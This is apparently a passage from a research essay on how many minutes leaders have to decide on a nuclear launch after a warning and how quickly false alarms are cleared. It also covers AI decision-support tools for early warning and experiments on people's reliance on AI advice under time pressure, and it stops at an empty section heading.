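Ford, a former State Department official, wants to give leaders more time without changing the alert posture. He distinguishes the risk that a country will deliberately start a nuclear war from the risk that one will start by accident. De-alerting reduces the risk of accidental war but may increase the risk of deliberate war, so people who worry about different risks have argued for years without addressing each other's concerns. He also thinks de-alerting addresses the wrong problem, because it removes the ability to launch on warning but not the incentive. Leaders would feel less need to hurry if they were confident that they could retaliate after an attack.

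Ford mainly proposes building command posts and communications that would survive an attack, so that riding one out becomes believable. During the Cold War this looked hopeless, since an enemy with tens of thousands of warheads could overwhelm any improvement. The Pentagon canceled Sanguine, a buried transmitter network for reaching submarines, partly for that reason. But by his figures the American war plan had shrunk from about 16,000 Soviet targets in 1985 to about 2,500 in 1995, and a treaty then awaiting ratification would limit each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. He thought survivable command might be practical with far fewer weapons on each side. His argument would be weaker if arsenals grew again.

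He would also expand missile defense, meaning interceptors that shoot down incoming warheads. A country that could stop a few missiles would not have to respond immediately to a report of a few. Of the best-known false alarms, this might have helped with the five missiles reported to Petrov in 1983 and the single Norwegian rocket in 1995. It would have helped little in 1979 or 1980, when American screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. Ford accepts that a defense good enough to stop a full attack would also be dangerous, because the first country to have one might be tempted to strike.

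People on both sides of the argument could support Ford's plan. In its 2010 review, the Obama administration rejected de-alerting but promised a stronger command system to "maximize Presidential decision time". But Ford's plan leaves the old deadline in place for any president who wants to keep the option of launching under attack. Falcone and colleagues think merely having the option encourages haste, because a president who lets it lapse will have to answer for the consequences. Launch under attack was extended to submarines in the 1980s, which suggests that making weapons survivable does not by itself slow the plans for using them. Three former heads of Strategic Command, George Lee Butler, Eugene Habiger and James Cartwright, have called for the United States to give up the option.

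### Gaining time with artificial intelligence

Some officials hope AI can free up minutes within the existing timetable by processing warnings faster. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) says it is developing "human-led decision support tools" to help leaders respond in complex, time-sensitive situations. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said that AI could give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He added that a human decision must always stay in the loop.

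The most detailed public description of such software in 2026 is a request for proposals from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, due September 24. The *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* would combine satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. It would have to display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Its alerts would carry confidence scores, and it would have to show its reasoning and the origin of its data. The alerts could go to a human analyst or directly into automated command systems.

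The request does not mention nuclear command. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents the project as help for missile-defense crews, who have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors. Military leaders also want AI for the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. The machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024 is closer to early warning. Agahi explains that the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, to reduce false tracks.

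Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some nuclear work continues, such as protecting command networks from cyberattack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI will appear first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools.

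Software of this kind would shorten the time between a sensor detecting something and a person understanding what it detected. It can't bring a missile into a radar's view any sooner or shorten the launch sequence. Even if software did all the warning crews' work instantly, the president would gain only about three minutes on Blair's timeline, for a total of about ten.

Experienced crews now use those three minutes to check the warning. Giving their time to a president who has never practiced could make the whole process less reliable. Slow analysis is also not always the cause of delay. In June 1980, the incident continued mostly because of the officers' procedures.

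AI might help more by giving people better information in the same few minutes. Agahi suggests that it could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect odd readings that point to a broken sensor. A tool that alerted a crew within seconds when one sensor's readings differed from all the others would be useful even if the deadline stayed the same. It would be less useful for judging whether a real rocket was part of an attack, which depends on politics as well as physics.

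It is hard to know how well such tools would work in a real attack. Falcone and colleagues point out that missile launches are rare, so developers would have to train the software partly on simulations, which are only as accurate as the intelligence they are based on. A system trained mostly on Russian and Chinese missiles might misread a new North Korean one. A system would also be right nearly every day just by reporting no attack, and operators might come to trust it too much. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises and war games are necessary but not enough.

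Even if the software works, it may not give the president more time. An adversary could cancel the gain with faster missiles, or with missiles that present sensors can't detect. Commanders may also come to expect faster answers. Isabelle Williams makes this point in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*. She doubts that human control means much if AI has compressed the timetable so far that people have to rely on AI to keep up. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) describes a more extreme result in military command generally, where software predicts an event and acts as soon as its confidence passes a set level. If both sides had such systems, their reactions to each other could produce a runaway crisis. White proposes that commanders set the confidence levels and build in automatic stops before any fighting starts, so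 that humans make their decision in advance.

The United States has lengthened its warning time before. In 1961, when it expected about 15 minutes of warning from radar, McNamara told a senator that this was enough to assess an attack, convene the president and his advisers, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. Satellites added about another 15 minutes in the 1970s. Some of that time went into checking one kind of sensor against another, which made warnings more trustworthy. But the satellites also made launch on warning look practical, and planners built that option around the longer warning. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work Ford summarizes, argues that the warning and command system ended up with less slack for dealing with surprises than it had during the Cuban missile crisis. Planners could use up the minutes that AI saves in the same way, unless a government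 first decides that its missiles don't have to leave before the incoming warheads land.

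## How many minutes a missile attack leaves, and how long false alarms take to clear

The dispute over the timetable is partly about how long the decision window is and how quickly people can establish that an alarm is false.

### The timeline of an attack

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, gives one of the fullest public timelines of a missile warning. It follows a Soviet land-based missile through a 30-minute flight. About 30 seconds after launch, a satellite sends a quick report of a possible missile. Reporting the launch point and direction takes another minute and a half, and the computers then take half a minute to classify the object as a threat or not. Radar confirmation takes three to seven minutes more, depending on the missile's path. The commander of NORAD needs about another half minute to decide whether to report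 high or low confidence in the warning. By then the missile has been in flight for six to ten minutes.

Marsh allows at least three minutes to launch the American missiles, including time to encode the order, decode it and check it. She thinks six is more realistic, because crews would be receiving a real order for the first time and might lose time to "shock, confusion, dismay, denial". With these figures, the president has 14 to 21 minutes to decide. If the attack comes from a submarine and the missiles arrive in 12 minutes, he has at most three minutes and may have none.

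*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) gives more recent figures. As in Blair's 2019 timeline, warning crews have about three minutes for their assessment. The head of Strategic Command then briefs the president on his options, in as little as 30 seconds if the threat seems urgent. The president takes a few seconds to confirm his identity with a code, and the Pentagon needs a couple of minutes to prepare and send the order. Silo crews can finish their checklist in a little over a minute. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's decision.

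Brown, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says land-based missiles take two minutes to launch and submarine missiles take 12. Blair puts the submarine figure at about 15. The longer launch time for submarines hardly affects the deadline, because submarines at sea can wait.

| Stage | Minutes | Source | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and report its direction | 2 | Marsh | |
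| Crews assess the warning | 3 | Blair | 4 to 8 with radar confirmation (Marsh) |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 0.5 at the shortest | Blair | About 1 for the whole conference (Marsh) |
| Authentication, transmission and launch | 5 at most | Blair | 2 (Brown); 3 to 6 (Marsh) |
| Everything except the president's choice | 10.5 | | |

Subtracting 10.5 minutes from a 30-minute flight leaves 19.5 minutes to decide. For a submarine-launched missile, Blair's flight time of 15 minutes leaves 4.5 minutes, and Marsh's of 12 minutes leaves 1.5. Waiting for radar would take another one to five minutes, which could use up all the decision time in the submarine case.

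Blair nevertheless says that a president may have to decide in six minutes or less, and Brown quotes an estimate of at most 12. One probable reason these figures are lower than 19.5 minutes is that the table leaves out the time needed to find the president and connect his advisers. Blair writes that in exercises and real incidents in the decade before 2018, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call.

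Planners also have to assume that submarine missiles would arrive first. Hart and Goldwater warned that these could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts, so the full warning system might work only for a short time after the first detection. In an attack with both kinds of missile, the president would therefore have to decide before the submarine missiles landed, although most of the warheads might still be 15 minutes away.

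At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel Odom of President Carter's national security staff to report a submarine-launched missile off the coast of Oregon. The alarm turned out to come from a falling rocket body. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made Odom "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". If he was counting to impact, sending and carrying out a launch order would have taken nearly all of that time.

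### Russia and China

Russian leaders probably have less time to decide than American ones. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated decision times for both superpowers, and Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) reused the estimates in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. The table gives the best guess in minutes, followed by the pessimistic and optimistic values.

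| Attack | If leaders wait for two kinds of sensor | If one kind is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles against the United States | 15.25 (8 to 22.5) | 20.25 (15 to 25.5) |
| Submarine missiles against the United States | 0 (0 to 2.5) | 3.25 (0 to 5.5) |
| Land-based missiles against Russia | 11 (2 to 20) | 16 (9 to 23) |
| Submarine missiles against Russia | 0 (0 to 1) | 0 (0 to 1) |

If an American submarine fired missiles from close to the Russian coast, Russia's leaders would have no time between a confirmed warning and the last moment for a coordinated response. This matters less if Russia still plans, as the Soviet Union did, to wait for explosions before it retaliates.

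The Russian figures are also less certain. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russian procedures work much like American ones. They relied for details on a 2004 book edited by Podvig, which says that the Russian system can issue a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone. In that case the criteria may be stricter, and the radar may have to track the target for longer than after a satellite detection.

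China acquired the means to launch on warning more recently. According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report on Chinese military power, China uses infrared satellites and large radars to detect incoming missiles in time to strike back before they explode, which is called an early-warning counterstrike. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that China probably has no firm rule requiring two kinds of sensor to agree, though they say outsiders can't be very confident about this.

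The evidence on China is mostly indirect. Chinese military writers emphasize fast reaction. A 2018 survey of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence found that the writers worried mainly about missed attacks, while American analysts were more concerned about false alarms. Chinese researchers also want to combine data from different sensors into a single assessment, partly with machine learning. This can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, but an officer who sees only the combined assessment may be unable to tell whether a satellite and a radar each detected the missile or whether one strong but mistaken signal produced the result.

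Chinese experts know about the danger. In 2021, one of them cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 in the army's newspaper as a reason not to automate retaliation. Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to automate it. They found many technical proposals for suppressing false alarms, but few for rules that would slow a launch.

### What the American counts include

Some later writers say that American crews held 3,703 "missile display conferences" in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and others say 147. Both figures come from Hart and Goldwater's report, where they are counts of different things.

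A missile display conference is the lowest of three levels at which the command posts consult one another. Most were routine and dealt with events other than threatening or ambiguous missile launches, such as a natural source of infrared light, or with a change in a sensor's position that could cause odd readings. Crews held separate conferences to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. The senators give no total for these, but their figures for the two periods add up to 147.

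| Kind of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 | About 7 a day |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 | 147 | About 2 a week |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 every 4 to 5 months |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Calling all 3,703 routine conferences false alarms greatly exaggerates how often anyone feared an attack. The 147 is closer to a count of false alarms, but it counts detections that crews had to evaluate, and some may have been real launches. In March 1980, for example, crews correctly detected Soviet missiles leaving the Kuril Islands. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a launch there was not unusual, but the area where one of the missiles might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

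Marsh obtained NORAD's figures for a longer period. Conferences over possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, with 999 in total over the seven years. She attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the increase is not evidence that the equipment was getting worse. There were only six threat assessment conferences, two a year from 1978 to 1980.

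NORAD has not released such counts since the mid-1980s, according to Barrett and colleagues. Blair says that even the most serious Cold War alarms did not reach the president. But in the decade or so before 2018, missile launches by North Korea, China, India, Pakistan and Iran increased so much that officials notified presidents of ambiguous threats several times. Strategic Command had also begun trying to alert the president earlier, sometimes before a missile had left the ground. Earlier alerts give the president more time, but they also mean he hears about more alarms that turn out to be harmless.

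### Alarms that outlast the window

A false alarm is most dangerous if it is still unresolved when the decision window closes. The simplest way to estimate how often this happens is to assume that crews have the same chance of clearing an alarm in every minute it lasts, no matter how long it has already lasted. Clearance times then follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. If L serious alarms occur each year, crews take m minutes on average to clear one, and the window lasts T minutes, then

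alarms a year still uncleared when the window closes = L × exp(−T/m)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five serious alarms a year and that crews clear 39 percent of the remaining alarms each minute, which makes the average clearing time two minutes. About 0.09 alarms a year, or one every 11 years, would outlast an eight-minute window. About 0.012 a year, or one every 81 years, would outlast a 12-minute window. The extra four minutes therefore reduce the number more than sevenfold.

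Only the ratio of T to m matters in the exponential part, so halving the clearance time helps as much as doubling the window. After June 1980, NORAD installed a display of the messages it was sending to the other command posts, and an alarm that sounded whenever one of those messages reported missiles. These should shorten the clearance time by letting crews find a fault like the failed chip much sooner, although the president's deadline stays the same.

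The president can still refuse to launch if an alarm has not been cleared. The expected number of mistaken launches is therefore the number of uncleared alarms multiplied by h0, the probability that he approves a launch when he reviews such an alarm.

### When one sensor is enough

Crews may need less evidence from sensors in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote an earlier book by Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (information about whether an enemy is likely to attack). Positive indications from any two were enough for high confidence. In a grave crisis, intelligence would already point toward an attack, so a warning from either satellites or radars could be enough.

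NORAD worried about sabotage, and in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. Under that rule, the 1961 relay-station fire that cut off the warning radars could have counted as evidence of a Soviet strike.

It makes some sense to consider a crisis when judging an alarm, because an attack is more likely then. Suppose a radar confirmation would multiply the odds that an alarm is real by nine. A crisis can make up for a missing confirmation if it has made real attacks nine times as common relative to false alarms, and it might well do that. But knowing that relations are terrible doesn't help anyone find out whether a chip has failed, and when only one sensor is in use, there is no other reading to contradict a false alarm caused by a fault in it.

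In exchange, leaders gain time. Wallace and colleagues' best guess is that accepting a warning from just one kind of sensor gives American leaders five more minutes in a land-based missile attack, and 3.25 minutes in a submarine attack, when they would otherwise have none. They concluded that without this rule leaders would have almost no time to recognize a false alarm, and that both superpowers expected to need it in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data, they calculated that a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

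A rough calculation, not theirs, shows how such a figure can arise. At the 1983 rate, crews would hold about 21 conferences over possible threats in a 30-day crisis. If they cleared these alarms in one minute on average, and every alarm left only 3.25 minutes, as in a submarine attack, there would be a 56 percent chance that at least one took too long to clear. If clearing took 3.5 minutes on average, this would be practically certain. But if every alarm looked like a land-based attack, with a window of 20.25 minutes, the chance would be only about 6 percent even with the slower clearance. The result varies too much with reasonable changes in the inputs to be precise, but it shows why submarine missiles are the main problem.

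Sennott and Crissey published a similar model in 1984. They treated every conference over a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that retaliation followed automatically if an alarm lasted too long. Marsh objected that people evaluate the data at every step and that separate computers control the missiles. Her criticism is fair if the model is meant to estimate the probability of war. Models of this kind are better at estimating how often leaders would have to decide without knowing whether an alarm was false.

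Her own calculation for the two-sensor rule was far more reassuring. She assumed one serious false alarm a year, so with one kind of sensor the president might face an unconfirmed warning about once a year. If two kinds had to agree, a second false alarm would have to overlap the first by at least three minutes, the time needed to launch. For a 30-minute land-based attack, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first, which has a probability of about 0.00005. Marsh concluded that this would happen less than once in 19,000 years.

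That figure depends on the alarms being independent, and they were not, since the chip that failed in 1980 produced three false displays in ten days. Marsh also writes that in all six threat assessment conferences the sensor sites had seen no launch. But Hart and Goldwater report that at least two of the six concerned real objects. A second sensor gives less protection when there is something to detect.

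### A yearly estimate of the risk

Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to such a launch, and ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

In calm periods, an alarm reaches the US or Russian president only if it rises to the level of a threat assessment conference and is then judged serious enough to pass on. In a crisis, a lower-level alarm can also reach the president if it is still unresolved when the time to decide runs out. Barrett and colleagues also included nuclear terrorism that looked like a missile attack, but it contributed little.

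| Input | Values used |
|---|---|
| Chance of a crisis in a given year | 0 to 6 percent, most likely 2 |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Alarms over possible threats, for each country | 43 to 255 a year |
| Alarms reaching a threat assessment conference | 0 or 2 a year |
| Mean clearance time | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 |
| Chance that a leader launches on a serious false alarm | Any value from 0 to 1, averaging one half in a crisis and one third otherwise |

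Counting the Cuban missile crisis as the only crisis in 50 years gives 2 percent as the most likely value for the yearly chance of a crisis. The median result was a 0.9 percent chance of a mistaken launch each year, and the mean was 2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. Assuming that leaders would never believe a warning in calm times lowered the median to 0.3 percent and the mean to 1 percent.

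The historical record doesn't narrow this range much. Barrett and colleagues point out that 37 years without such a war would be statistically surprising only if the yearly risk were above about 8 percent.

The weakest input is the chance that a leader launches. Nobody has data on it, so Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability as equally likely. For calm periods, they then counted one case in which a leader faced a false alarm and did not launch, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which lowered the average from one half to one third. If Podvig is right to doubt that Yeltsin ever faced that decision, the case should be removed, and the estimated chance of a launch would rise back to one half even though the historical record would look less alarming.

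The model is more useful for comparisons, which is how its creators recommend using it. One comparison isolates the effect of the time available. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines so far away that every missile took as long to arrive as a land-based one, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. There would be just as many false alarms, but crews could clear more of them in time.

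### The effect of a few slow alarms

These benefits of a longer window depend on the exponential formula, which Barrett and colleagues say they chose more for mathematical reasons than because of data. Under this formula, an old alarm is as likely to be cleared in the next minute as a new one. Real alarms are probably harder to clear as they get older, because one that is still unresolved after ten minutes of checking is likely to have an unfamiliar cause.

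Suppose one serious alarm in 20 is this hard to clear and takes 30 minutes on average, while the rest still take two. The table compares how many alarms a year would last longer than the window, again assuming five serious alarms a year.

| Window | All alarms take 2 minutes on average | One in 20 takes 30 minutes on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 8 minutes | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 12 minutes | 0.012 | 0.18 |
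| 20 minutes | 0.0002 | 0.13 |

Lengthening the window from eight to 12 minutes now removes only about a third of the uncleared alarms, instead of almost seven-eighths. Nearly all the alarms still uncleared at 12 minutes are slow ones.

An analyst who looked only at the average clearance time could easily miss the slow alarms. The average in the mixture is 3.4 minutes, almost the same as the 3.5 that Barrett and colleagues considered most likely. Putting 3.4 into the simple formula for a 20-minute window gives 0.014 uncleared alarms a year, about a ninth of the true number in the example. Records therefore need to include the slowest cases as well as the average, but there have been too few serious alarms to say how common slow cases are.

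The moonrise false alarm at Thule, for example, took 15 to 20 minutes to clear. Outside the military, Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018 lasted 38 minutes, according to Route Fifty's *Hawaii and the Horror of Human Error* (2018). Although that alert went to the public rather than to a president, it shows that a correction can take longer than a missile's entire flight.

Even a false alarm that is cleared fairly quickly can come close to reaching the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that in November 1979, Carter's national security adviser was about to telephone him when word came that the attack was not real. The alert lasted six minutes by Borning's account.

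How long an alarm takes to clear also depends on what counts as clearing it. The false alarm of June 3, 1980 took three minutes if we count until NORAD reported clear sensors, or 29 if we count until it gave its formal "no". For the formula, an alarm is cleared when the person who has to decide receives an answer he trusts. An early answer from a duty officer might be enough for a president in peacetime, but perhaps not in a crisis.

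The exponential formula is also wrong for very long alarms, but in the opposite direction. Marsh points out that if the computer predicts an impact in 10 minutes and nothing has landed after 15, there was probably no launch. Most of the remaining false alarms would clear then, including those whose cause nobody had found, but a president who wanted to launch before impact would already have had to decide.

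## What experiments show about judgment against a deadline

A longer decision window gives crews more time to clear an alarm. Researchers can test whether it also improves the final decision-maker's judgment, at least with students, doctors and paid volunteers as subjects.

### What an extra minute adds

People who take longer over a judgment usually make fewer mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. A simple model shows how much each minute should be worth. A reviewer has to say whether an alarm is real or false, and starts with no leaning either way. Every minute brings some evidence, which points toward the truth on average but is noisy. If u is the average strength of a minute's evidence and s is the size of the noise, the chance of being right after t minutes is

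accuracy = Φ(u√t/s)

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The square root is there because evidence adds up faster than noise. In 16 minutes a person gathers 16 times as much evidence as in one, but the random errors partly cancel, so the noise is only four times as large.

If a reviewer is right 69 percent of the time after one minute, u/s is 0.5, and the same reviewer would be right 84 percent of the time after four minutes and 98 percent after 16. With the same u/s, a president would be wrong about 11 percent of the time after six minutes and about 4 percent after 12.

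False alarms, however, may far outnumber real ones. At the illustrative odds of 1 to 99 used earlier, a reviewer must be 99 percent accurate for an approval to be as likely right as wrong. This reviewer would need almost 22 minutes to reach that accuracy, more than the 19.5 minutes left for a decision in a land-based missile attack.

If the reviewer has no independent evidence, u is zero and his accuracy stays at 50 percent however long he looks at the same screen.

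The model leaves out a lot. Evidence about a missile attack arrives unevenly, so a reviewer's accuracy might hardly change for several minutes and then jump when the radars should be able to see any missile. The formula also assumes that errors cancel out. If one fault has corrupted everything the reviewer can consult, more checking will only make the reviewer more confident in the wrong answer. And people often stop looking once they have an answer that seems good enough.

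The least realistic assumption is that the reviewer starts with no leaning. A computer has just reported an attack, and he probably has some opinion of how reliable the computer is. Suppose he believes, correctly, that its reports are right nine times in ten, and he combines that record with his own evidence using Bayes' rule. With u/s still at 0.5, he refuses a false alarm after t minutes with probability Φ((0.5t − ln 9)/√t), and a real one with probability Φ((−0.5t − ln 9)/√t). The term ln 9, about 2.2, is the weight he gives the computer's record.

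| Time to check | Real alarms approved | False alarms approved | Likelihood ratio of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Over 99% | 96% | 1.04 |
| 4 minutes | 98% | 54% | 1.8 |
| 16 minutes | 99% | 7% | 14 |

After one minute, this man accepts almost everything the computer recommends. His reasoning is sound, because on his own he would be right 69 percent of the time, while the computer is right 90 percent of the time. Given 16 minutes, he catches most of its errors.

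Frequent agreement with a computer is not enough to show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. A hurried reviewer may have checked the output and found too little reason to reject it. To tell whether people are biased, an experimenter has to know either what they would have decided without the computer or whether they follow it more than its track record justifies.

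### Reviewing a computer's advice in seconds

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct test of how time affects judgment. In the experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They practiced on 15 students and learned the right answers, then judged 36 more with an AI model's prediction for each on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, with the same limit throughout each block, and could not move on early.

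The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85 percent accurate, but only 58 percent of the predictions shown in the test were right, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions of medium difficulty. A participant who had learned the task should have been able to catch these errors.

Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent of the time when they had 25 seconds. They disagreed with the predictions for the other 28 students about 10 percent of the time, regardless of how long they had.

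People approved about 90 percent of the ordinary predictions however much time they had, but their approval of the reversed ones fell from 52 percent to 33 percent as the time increased. The likelihood ratio, which compares these two approval rates, rose from about 1.7 to 2.7. Haste therefore made their reliance on the AI less selective. If it had simply made them erratic, they would also have rejected more of the ordinary predictions. The figures are rough because a quarter of the ordinary predictions were also wrong.

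Participants rarely objected to the ordinary predictions, where the natural errors occurred, and more time made no difference. Rastogi and colleagues think people knew no more about these students than the AI did. The formula predicts this when u is close to zero.

That experiment cannot show how much people's own skill suffered, because everyone had advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) included a group without advice. Participants played doctors prescribing medicine to sick aliens, using a list of rules and symptoms. Each alien had a best medicine, worth full marks, and a second-best one, worth half. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, the second-best 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, so someone who always followed it would score about 70 percent.

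In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw no clock. Others saw one timer for the whole session and another that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned red at zero, but participants could take longer on that alien. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants accepted.

| Advice | Score without timers | Score with timers | Seconds per alien, without and with timers | Overreliance without timers | Overreliance with timers |
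|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 and 44 | | |
| Shown with the question | 77% | 74% | 76 and 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 and 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mixture of the three | 73% | 73% | 76 and 54 | 50% | 44% |

Without advice, hurried people lost a good deal of skill, but they still scored 51 percent, much better than the 30 percent expected from guessing among five medicines. With advice shown from the start, the hurried group scored almost as well as the unhurried one, but accepted many more bad recommendations. Haste impaired their own reasoning, and they relied more on the computer's advice. This was mostly sensible, since the computer scored 70 percent.

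Participants still turned down 41 percent of the flawed recommendations, so they were not approving them automatically. But they scored only about four points better than the computer.

The average also hides a difference between people. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how often they accepted flawed advice. The half who accepted less of it beat the computer's score even with the timers running, while the other half did not. Participants' behavior in the first ten minutes predicted which group they would be in during the last ten. Under the same deadline, one reviewer can therefore improve on the computer's judgment while another adds almost nothing.

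The smaller experiment, with 159 people, found no clear effect of time pressure on overreliance. Each participant alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. When advice was shown with the question, overreliance was 56 percent with the timer and 51 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers noticed that after people had worked against the clock once, they kept working quickly when the timer was gone. If the same happens to warning crews who always drill at top speed, some might not use extra minutes even when they have them.

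### Experts under a countdown

Volunteers sorting imaginary patients may not behave like professionals. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who worked in pathology, most of them with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

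This design comes close to separating automation bias from ordinary agreement, because the researchers knew what each expert thought before seeing the advice. They looked for cases in which an expert's initial estimate was on the correct side of a 25 percent threshold that matters for genetic testing, but the expert then followed a mistaken AI to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 judgments, or about 7 percent. Half of the 38 occurred under the countdown, so time pressure did not make such reversals more common.

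The countdown did seem to make the experts' estimates worse in those cases. They were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Across all the images, reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when time was short, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer). More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

With only 19 reversals on each side, the study could have missed a moderate change in how often they happen. Some of the 38 may not be due to the AI. An expert's estimate can drift across the threshold from one sitting to the next, and no group judged the images twice without help to show how often that happens.

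The same data also give a good reason to use the AI. Experts working alone were off by 13.6 points on average without a countdown and 15.3 with one. With the AI, they were off by 12.2 even under the countdown, so hurried experts with the AI did slightly better than unhurried experts without it. But when the question was which side of the threshold a sample fell on, the AI led experts to give up a correct answer 38 times and an incorrect one 29 times. A launch decision is more like the threshold question than the percentage estimate, because it is either right or wrong.

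Other experiments have found the opposite effect of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite 2008 work by Rice and colleagues in which hurried people depended more on automation, and 2022 work by Rieger and Manzey in which they depended less. Experiments by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues describe, suggest one reason. Participants decided for themselves before seeing the AI's answer, and they usually followed it less when they had less time to revise.

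Haste may make people stay with whatever answer they already have, which would explain most of these results. That answer is the computer's if they have seen no other, or their own if they have reached one. In missile warning, the computer nearly always gives its answer before the officer has formed one. But an officer can also come on duty with an opinion about the equipment, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

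### Putting the person's judgment first

If that explanation is right, when people see the AI's advice matters as well as how much time they have. Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that people accept bad advice from an AI less often when they must commit to an answer before seeing it. Swaroop and colleagues found that this still worked under their timers, where overreliance was 44 percent for people who answered first and 59 percent for people who saw the advice with the question. Answering first took 14 seconds more per alien, about a third longer. In a follow-up analysis of hard puzzles, it raised the score of the more compliant participants from 55 percent to 70 percent. The others did just as well either way, but took longer when they answered first.

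A warning crew can't decide whether there is an attack before the computer raises the alarm, because the alarm starts the review. The crew could still look at the sensors' own data before seeing the computer's assessment of how serious the warning is. After June 1980, the Air Force made a change along these lines by requiring the duty officer at Strategic Air Command to compare the sensors' direct data with NORAD's display before alerting the bombers. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), on emergency medicine, describes a similar shift in research on decision aids, from software that recommends an answer toward software that only organizes the information.

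Rastogi and colleagues tried giving people more time where it would help most. People had 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence in its prediction and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. Overall accuracy was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time, though people who were told the AI's confidence overruled more of its low-confidence mistakes. Dividing time this way would be dangerous for missile warning, because the computer rated Petrov's false alarm at its highest level of reliability and he would have had the least time to question it.

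Explanations from the computer may not help much either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment without a deadline. Participants followed an AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, as a good review requires, but they told the two apart best when they saw its prediction without an explanation. The most insistently persuasive explanations slowed them down considerably, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared. Designers who want a warning system to show its reasoning should count reading time as part of the decision window.

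Most of these experiments also require people to give an answer, though the most useful thing a crew can tell a president may be that it doesn't know. Advice seems to discourage people from saying so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who were free to decline to answer, and under no time pressure, declined 36 percent of the time without an AI to ask and 6 percent of the time with one. An AI that always gives a verdict on a radar track could likewise make crews report low confidence to commanders less often, even if they know no more than before.

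### The Nuclear Biscuit

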